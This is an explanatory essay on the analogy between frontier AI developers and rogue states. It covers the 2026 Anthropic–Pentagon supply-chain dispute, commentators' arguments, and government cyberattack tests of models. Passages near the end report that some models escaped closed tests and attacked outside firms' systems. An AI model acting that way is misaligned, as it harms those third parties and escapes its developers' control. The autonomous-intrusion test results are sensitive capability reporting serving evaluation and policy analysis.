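# Frontier AI developers compared with rogue states: the analogy and its use in AI policy

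## What a rogue state is, and what a frontier AI developer is

"Rogue state" is a label that mainly the United States has given to governments it accuses of seeking weapons of mass destruction, defying international rules and threatening others. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some writers on AI policy argue that these companies are coming to resemble rogue states because they hold dangerous capabilities that governments cannot monitor or control. Anyone who makes this comparison borrows both the term, which American officials and scholars have disputed for about thirty years, and the policies attached to it.

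### History of the label

Talk of "pariah" and "outlaw" states goes back to the 1970s, according to the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book*. American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy* recounts that President Reagan denounced "outlaw states" in July 1985. Military planners took up the idea as the Cold War ended. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) says senior Pentagon officials began speaking in 1990 of well-armed, hostile powers in the Third World. In April of that year, the Army's chief of staff, General Carl Vuono, pointed to these powers' tanks, ballistic missiles and chemical weapons, and argued that the Army had to remain able to defeat such threats anywhere.

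According to the Hoover Institution, President Clinton brought the phrase "rogue state" into official use with a speech in Brussels about the danger that Iranian and Libyan missiles posed to Europe. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, set out the doctrine in *Confronting Backlash States*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. Lake (1994) described Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as regimes that resisted a worldwide trend towards democracy and free markets. He charged them with frequent aggression, growing ties to one another, rule by coercive cliques and a chronic inability to deal constructively with the outside world. He thought a siege mentality drove them to seek weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. He argued that the United States, as the only superpower, had a special responsibility to neutralise and contain these regimes, and perhaps in time to transform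 them.

The same administration dropped the phrase six years later. On 19 June 2000 the Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said in a radio interview that Washington would now speak of "states of concern". The government eased some of its sanctions on North Korea the same day. Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) that the countries had evolved in different directions. Iran had become somewhat more democratic at home, and Libya had done part of what the United Nations asked of it over terrorism. An unnamed official quoted by the Acronym Institute said that some of these countries were not as bad as they used to be. Boucher said that the new description did not change policy. When a reporter asked how many states of concern there were, he declined to give a number.

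In his State of the Union address, *An axis of evil*, on 29 January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, Bush (2002) applied that phrase to North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In September 2002 the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy, restored the term "rogue states" to official doctrine.

### Criteria and policies

The label "rogue state" has no formal standing in international law (Litwak 2008), and O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, found no objective criteria behind it. "State sponsor of terrorism," by contrast, is a legal designation made by the State Department, and it brings limits on foreign aid, a ban on arms sales and tighter control of sensitive exports.

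O'Sullivan lists four behaviours that the named countries were supposed to have in common: the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism, disregard for human rights, and vocal hostility to the United States. The 2002 strategy added contempt for international law, broken treaties and threats to neighbours. Apart from the pursuit of weapons, everything on these lists concerns how a state behaves rather than what it has or wants to have. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and the United States does not call them rogues, so dangerous capability alone has never been enough to earn the label.

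American governments responded with a fairly stable set of policies, of which economic sanctions were the most common. The United States imposed its own sanctions on Iran and also legislated "secondary" sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for investing in the Iranian energy sector, though presidents kept these from taking effect against Europeans. A narrower measure is the denial of inputs, which means withholding the goods that a weapons programme needs. When the United States eased its sanctions on North Korea in June 2000, it allowed trade in consumer goods again but kept the ban on exports of military and "dual-use" items (those with both civil and military uses).

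Iraq was the major test of inspection. Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made the destruction of Iraq's weapons, verified by inspectors, part of the cease-fire after the Gulf War. By 2000, O'Sullivan writes, Iraq preferred enormous economic losses to letting the inspectors work. Libya is the usual example of isolation. Wilson Quarterly's *Regime Change 2.0* describes how the United Nations isolated Libya diplomatically and the Bush administration declared that it could come out of isolation once it had agreed to disarm.

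Deterrence means threatening retaliation to prevent an attack. A 1995 study by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, shifted the focus of deterrence from the Soviet Union to states such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea. It recommended that the United States appear "irrational and vindictive" if anyone attacked its vital interests. Officials doubted whether deterrence would work. Boucher justified missile defence by saying that some states with missiles did not seem bound by the strategic stability that held between Washington and Moscow.

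The last of these is preventive force, which means attacking a threat before it matures. The Bush doctrine called this "pre-emptive" action, and EBSCO's research guide describes the claimed right to pre-emption as perhaps the doctrine's most significant element. A government that attacks this early has to rely on an estimate of hidden capabilities, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, a US military news report published by DVIDS the year before, carried the official assertion that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing nuclear ones. That estimate was wrong, and the search after the invasion found no stockpiles.

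O'Sullivan, writing before the Iraq war, judged the punitive policies' record unimpressive. Covert action had removed none of the rulers it aimed at. Other countries kept trading with the targeted states, and swings in the oil price affected the economies of Iran and Libya more than American sanctions did. The main exception to the pattern was the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its nuclear weapons programme in exchange for fuel oil, food and the promise of two reactors that would be hard to use for making bombs. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

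The lesson of the later history is disputed. The Bush administration credited the Iraq war with Libya's disarmament, which came eight months after the fall of Saddam Hussein. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2005) draws on Ted Galen Carpenter and Charles Peña for the opposite reading, that the threat of preventive war gave North Korea and Iran a good reason to want a bomb. Each reading could be true of the countries it describes.

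### Objections to the label

That possibility is close to Robert Litwak's main criticism of the policy. Litwak, who had directed nonproliferation and export controls on the National Security Council staff, argues in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000) that the policy lumps together countries with little in common and so distorts decisions about each of them. Once officials have branded a country a rogue, he argues, any course other than full containment and isolation becomes politically difficult, even when the country changes. Allies in Europe and Asia resented the sanctions. Litwak wanted officials to use "differentiated" strategies of containment, fitted to each state's circumstances.

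He also thought the choice of which states to call rogue was political. Cuba had no programme for weapons of mass destruction, but calling it a rogue pleased Cuban émigré voters in south Florida. Pakistan and Syria had links to terrorism but were not given the label because Washington needed their help. It was even uncertain which states were on the list, as the Mail & Guardian's *USA drops “rogue state” classification* (2000) includes Syria among seven rogue states.

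The label has had defenders. Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil* argues that words such as "rogue" and "outlaw" help mobilise democratic publics against states that seek terrible weapons and sponsor terrorism. A hostile review of Litwak's book, the Washington Examiner's *Rogue Rage*, objects that a government that avoids condemning words also escapes the duty to match punishment to offence. O'Sullivan grants that the label won domestic support for hard-line policies, but argues that a public that believes a country is beyond rehabilitation will not accept a bargain with it. She proposes calling certain behaviours "rogue" instead of regimes, so that a government can lose the label by changing what it does. This answers the Examiner's objection fairly well, because it keeps the link between offence and penalty.

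A more radical objection concerns the states that apply the label. Chomsky (1998), in *Rogue States*, notes that the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force on their own judgement except in self-defence against armed attack, and finds that the United States fails this standard along with Iraq. His 2000 book, also called *Rogue States*, separates a propagandistic use of the term, for assorted enemies, from a literal use, for any state that does not regard itself as bound by international norms. He expects the most powerful states to fit the literal sense, because little outside them can hold them back. The philosopher Jacques Derrida goes further in *Rogues*, arguing that sovereignty always includes a power to set the law aside, so every sovereign state is something of a rogue, and the strong states that apply the label are the foremost. Litwak's objection allows for careful use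 of the criteria, whereas Chomsky and Derrida, though they do not reject the criteria, deny that a great power can be trusted to apply them.

### What a frontier developer does

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are businesses. Their models write text and computer code, answer questions, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. All three have the United States as their home state, meaning the state under whose law a developer is incorporated and mainly operates.

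To build a model, a developer first needs compute, meaning tens of thousands of specialised chips and the data centres that hold and power them. During training, software runs huge quantities of text, code and images through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a large file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other chips or train it to stop refusing requests. Many developers therefore guard their weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download.

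AI developers often use a new model inside the company before any customer has access to it, a practice called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Outsiders may not know that the model exists.

Frontier AI development is comparable to a weapons programme in some ways. Compute, like uranium enrichment equipment, is bulky and expensive, and few suppliers can provide it. But copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas a state has to build each additional warhead.

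The word "rogue" already has other uses in discussions of AI. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside what its developer authorised. An example would be an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, that is told to attack a closed test network but escapes it and breaks into a real firm's servers. A rogue actor is a person, group or state that would use AI to do serious harm, such as a terrorist cell that asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. North Korea, the standard example of a rogue state, would also be a rogue actor if its hackers stole a model's weights and used them to rob banks.

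In the last two cases the developer may be careless, or a victim. Comparing the developer itself with a rogue state is a charge about the company's own capabilities and conduct. An escaped agent supports that charge only when combined with other facts, such as what the company knew beforehand and did afterwards.

### How an argument from analogy works

The charge rests on an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of such arguments. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises support the conclusion to some degree but never make it certain. In policy, the further feature is usually that governments are right to treat the source in a certain way, and the conclusion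 is that they should treat the target similarly.

The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments in two columns. A reconstruction of the present one in her manner, with claims on the right that are all open to dispute, looks like this:

| Rogue state (source) | Frontier AI developer (target) |
|---|---|
| Seeks weapons of mass destruction | Trains models that could help cause mass harm |
| Keeps inspectors out | Uses its newest models where governments cannot see them |
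| Breaks treaties and defies the Security Council | Evades or ignores rules |
| Threatens other states | Exposes people in other countries to harm |
| *Treatment:* sanctions, denial of inputs, inspection, isolation, deterrence, force | *Inferred treatment:* some counterpart, such as control over chips or inspection of laboratories |

Counting the matching rows does little to show whether the analogy holds. In the encyclopedia's example, swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length share a formal structure, but that gives no reason to infer other properties of line segments from those of swans. The argument depends on the connection, within the left-hand column, between the shared properties and the feature it transfers to the right-hand column. Hesse required that connection to be causal, and she rejected any analogy in which an essential property of the source is known to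 be missing from the target. *By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha 2009) similarly requires a clearly stated relationship that can be generalised.

Courts reason this way when deciding whether to treat a new case like an earlier one. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone, and the woman had no chance to examine the contents before drinking. A later court extended the duty to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to the case of a workman injured by a defective crane. The crane was dangerous and badly made, like the ginger beer, but the workman had been able to examine it and knew of its defects, so the justification for the duty did not apply.

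The same test applies separately to each rogue-state policy, because the policies rest on different grounds. Denying inputs makes sense wherever a dangerous programme depends on goods that others control, whether or not its owner is hostile or a state. Deterrence assumes an adversary that might choose to attack and would fear retaliation. Governments turn to sanctions and military force when no court or police force has authority over the offender. A company is subject to such authority in its home state. If that state can compel it to admit inspectors or stop a training run, the usual reason for treating it as a foreign adversary no longer applies, even if many rows of the table match.

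## How AI developers came to be compared with rogue states

The claim that companies can hold some of the powers of a state predates the present argument about AI. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty. He argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon write and enforce the rules of digital space, while governments rule territory. One of his examples was the suspension of President Trump's accounts by Facebook and Twitter, on their own authority, after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Bremmer was describing a new kind of power, and AI developers were not his main subject.

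The comparison with a rogue state took shape in early 2026 and drew mainly on a remark by the head of an AI developer. In January, the US government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the idea was crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes him. His analogy compared the chips to nuclear weapons and China to North Korea. By early March, a dispute over a military contract had prompted Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, to put Anthropic itself in North Korea's position.

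### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks.

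Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In a public statement, Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

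Semafor reported that, soon after American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a contractor whose platform gives the government access to Claude. The executive told the Pentagon that the official had seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denied that it had objected to the operation.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from the appeal court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei's statement said the department had by then threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to designate the company a supply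 chain risk. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

A supply chain risk designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced one against Anthropic on social media. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even non-military business.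 Late the same day OpenAI said it had agreed terms for the use of its models in classified settings.

Anthropic protested that the United States had reserved this label for its adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. The ban on contractors also resembled the secondary sanctions over Iran, because it penalised third parties for dealing with the target. Thompson pointed out that the ban could have ruined Anthropic, which rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all military contractors. He also thought Hegseth had claimed more power than the law gave him, because the law covered only work done under government contracts.

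Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, his Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

### The court rulings

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction in late March, blocking the government's measures while the case went on, and that the government appealed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s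 ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Both courts then reached final decisions, and they disagreed. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the statute before her, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. She also wrote that the "record is slim", referring to the documents the government had produced to justify its actions.

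On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that the restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". It also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing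 the company for its views on AI policy, and found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" in the company's conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

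Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, supported the petition. They said the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

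The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. At that point the September ruling still stood, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

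The litigation gives mixed support to a comparison with rogue states. Anthropic publicly declined a contract term and then went to court, which is very different from breaking a treaty. The September majority did not need to find the company hostile, and Lin held that it did not fit the definition of an adversary. But the majority did identify a real form of power, since a developer can train limits into a model that constrain what a military customer can do with it.

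### Thompson's argument

Thompson published *Anthropic and Alignment* a few days after the announcement of 27 February, while the United States was attacking Iran. He begins by arguing that nobody can enforce international law against an unwilling state, and that the United Nations acts only as far as its members allow. In his view, the outcome of disputes between states therefore depends on which of them can project force and coerce the others.

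Thompson's examples are Iran and North Korea. One American argument for attacking Iran was that it was still pursuing nuclear weapons. North Korea already has them, which makes any attack on it much more complicated. As he puts it, "we can bomb Iran, but we can't North Korea". He infers that some capabilities are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.

Thompson then takes Amodei's remark at Davos literally. If AI is as important as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is acquiring a power base that could rival the American military, and the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. He concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei. He grants that current models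 come nowhere near rivalling the military, but his argument is about where AI is heading, and he notes that nobody has predicted that course more insistently than Amodei.

Thompson separates this from an argument about democracy made by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military, and adds that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are too open to dispute to settle the question in a contract. Thompson agrees, and also complains that Amodei is unelected and unaccountable. But he calls his own argument "more basic and brutal", because it would apply to any state facing a rival centre of power on its territory.

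The argument is weak where it moves from refusing a customer to deterring a state. North Korea's bombs protect it because it could use them, whereas Anthropic could only withhold a service. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and Thompson himself expected an alternative to take Claude's place. A developer would need a large lead over its rivals before a refusal could limit what the United States does. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, though she thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development.

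He also starts from the premise that international law is fake because no authority stands above states, which doesn't carry over to Anthropic. North Korea has no court to sue in or obey comparable to the U.S. courts, which have authority over both Anthropic and the Department of War. Lin ruled against the government, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company.

### Replies to Thompson

Some readers thought the essay defended coercion. According to Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read the same passage as a case against "corporatocracy", meaning rule by companies, and complained that Congress was absent from the affair. A post on the personal blog Birchtree accused Thompson of arguing that it is good for the government to make a private company do whatever it says.

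Thompson replies that he was describing how power works, not endorsing the Department of War's conduct. *Ben Thompson* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of his position, adds that he is critical of the administration's approach to digital surveillance. His essay partly supports this reply. He writes that he does not want Anthropic destroyed, calls the designation an extreme measure, and wants new laws to deal with surveillance by AI. But he also says he would rather the American government held this power than Amodei, and he tells Anthropic to align itself with reality, which is advice as well as description. The distinction matters for policy because a prediction that states will crush their rivals does not justify a government in doing so.

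Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, questioned whether the government's response was justified, in a post that Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes at length. He thinks that private firms probably should not set policy limits of this kind on the military, and that the military probably should not accept them. But the Biden administration had accepted them, and so had the Trump administration until it changed its mind. The contract was legal, and Ball argues that the rational response was to cancel it and explain publicly why such terms were unacceptable. The government instead turned to a power that he describes as reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese company Huawei. He thinks the government was telling every American company to do business on its terms or lose its business, and that this undermined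 the principle of private property.

Ball's objection does not depend on how powerful AI is, so it does not weaken Thompson's prediction, but it is a reason against treating a domestic company as a foreign enemy when an ordinary remedy is available. On the other side, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned more bluntly that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also failed the military, the government would end up nationalising its technology.

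### Companies as owners of weapons

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he sides with Thompson. His argument starts from the state's monopoly on force. A state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it, which is why American law lets a citizen own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working cannon. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Smith concludes that a company demanding full control over frontier AI is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons.

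Smith argues that, in the extreme case, a company that alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would make its chief executive "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each had one, their chief executives would be a small group of warlords. He thinks Anthropic can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting.

Smith's reasoning depends on "full control", but Anthropic wanted only to exclude two uses and was willing to supply the rest. The second half of his essay is about a different danger. He imagines an angry teenager who strips the safeguards from an AI agent and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Here the rogue actor is a customer and the developer is the careless supplier of a weapon, so the natural remedy is licensing like that for guns.

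*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), a thought experiment published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), puts the reader in the position of President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan that may kill enormous numbers of people. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer telephones. In this version, he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private fast food and weapons company that has just tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready. Truman offers to buy them, and Oppenheimer replies that his board is uncomfortable with their use against cities. The company will stage a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or sell a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. It will keep its own arsenal, with full ability to disable the switch.

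Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious. He thinks that anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power more, and that until they do, "America is all we have". The switch fairly represents the restrictions Anthropic trained into Claude. But the story is inaccurate in making McBombalds the only seller. It also assumes that AI is already the weapon its makers expect it to become, an assumption Thompson rejected.

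Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO with a background in arms control, wrote *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* in August 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that some of their models had escaped closed tests and attacked the systems of outside companies. It comes closer than the others to comparing a developer to a rogue state. Daalder observes that the United States was fighting a war to keep Iran from building a bomb, yet governments require nothing of a private company whose own chief executive calls its technology comparably dangerous. By contrast, civilian nuclear work is subject to international inspection and licensing, and drug companies must complete years of trials before they sell anything.

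Daalder blames the lack of control on fear of falling behind, with companies worried about less careful competitors and the US government worried about China. He recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of all atomic energy, which failed because it required the only nuclear power to give up its advantage on a promise that others would follow. He favors public ownership, and suggests that Anthropic's investors, who could raise a trillion dollars or more by listing the company on the stock market, sell it to the European Union instead. One reader commented that a government wanting to discipline the owners of AI companies could simply freeze their accounts, as it does when it imposes sanctions.

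All four writers base their estimate of AI's power largely on what the people who build it say, above all Amodei. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump also relied on Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it backed the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Such statements are weak evidence because, although developers know their models better than anyone, they gain customers and investors when people think the models are powerful. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) lists "having people believe your own hype" as one of the two big risks that American AI companies face.

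Nuclear comparisons also obscure who does the harm. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* likens an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the head of a frontier developer, who can release a model that may eventually harm millions. Unlike a launch order, which kills directly, a released model causes harm later, through people who choose to misuse it.

### Uses of the word "rogue"

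Thompson, Smith, Torenberg and Daalder all make their case without calling an AI developer a "rogue state". Explicit uses seem to be rare, and it is unclear who first applied the phrase to a developer.

In writing about AI, "rogue" more often refers to users or models than to developers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of capable AI would make it easier for "rogue actors" to cause catastrophe, meaning people who should not get hold of the technology. They propose a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear kind, but it works between states. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. When reporters wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI was "going rogue", they meant the models that had escaped their tests. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, doubted that the metaphor helped anyone understand those failures.

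### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole comparison, so the version below is a reconstruction from their arguments and the usual criteria for a rogue state.

1. Frontier AI developers have capabilities of a kind that only states used to have.
2. Governments cannot see what those capabilities are.
3. Governments cannot control the developers.
4. The developers defy accepted rules.

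Therefore governments should apply to AI developers the policies that they apply to rogue states.

Of the three premises, Thompson, Smith and Torenberg argue for the first, mostly as a forecast. Daalder gives some support to the second. By his account, Anthropic discovered its models' attacks only when it reviewed its logs after OpenAI's disclosure, and a government could hardly have known about them sooner. Thompson and Smith fear that the third will come true, but they advise Anthropic to submit, which assumes that the American government can still compel the company.

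The fourth premise has the least support in these texts, yet the argument depends heavily on it, because capability alone does not make a state a rogue. Openly refusing a contract term is weak evidence of defiance, and attacks by escaped models are evidence of it only if the developer was at fault.

The conclusion also goes further than the writers do. Smith wants Anthropic to submit to the state, and Daalder wants a public body to buy it. Both remedies depend on legal authority over the company. Thompson comes closest to a rogue-state policy when he speaks of destroying Anthropic, but he says he does not want that to happen.

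## Whether an AI developer can have the power of a state

Thompson, Smith and Torenberg argued that AI developers are gaining capabilities that only states used to have, relying mostly on what the developers say about their own technology. Since April 2026, government testers have published their own evidence, mostly about cyberattacks.

The premise needs a narrow meaning of power. North Korea interested Thompson because its bombs limit what even the United States dares to do. In that sense, a developer has the power of a state if a government wants to act against it but holds back because of what the developer could do in return. The developer might threaten harm, as North Korea does, or the government might depend so heavily on the developer's models that it could not risk losing them. Money helps with both, but it is not enough. A company can be richer than a small country, and can influence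 laws through lobbying and donations, yet have no such hold over a government, which can still fine it or break it up.

### Cyberattack tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before release, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

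The network was a fairly easy target. Nobody was defending it, AISI gave the model access to it at the start, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

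By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports how long a cyber task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest models have since beaten that trend. The estimate is uncertain at the top end, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

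On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws unknown to a system's makers, and build working attacks on them, in many hardened critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

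In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also attacked an operating system in a similar way, giving an ordinary user's account full control.

The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but it is hard to dismiss as advertising because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In an outside test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set that uses real software and hardware, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

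AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test on the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine with no login credentials for the network and had to gain administrative control of the part that held the research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to remain a challenge "for much longer", according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI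 model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and a setup error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. But he noted that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

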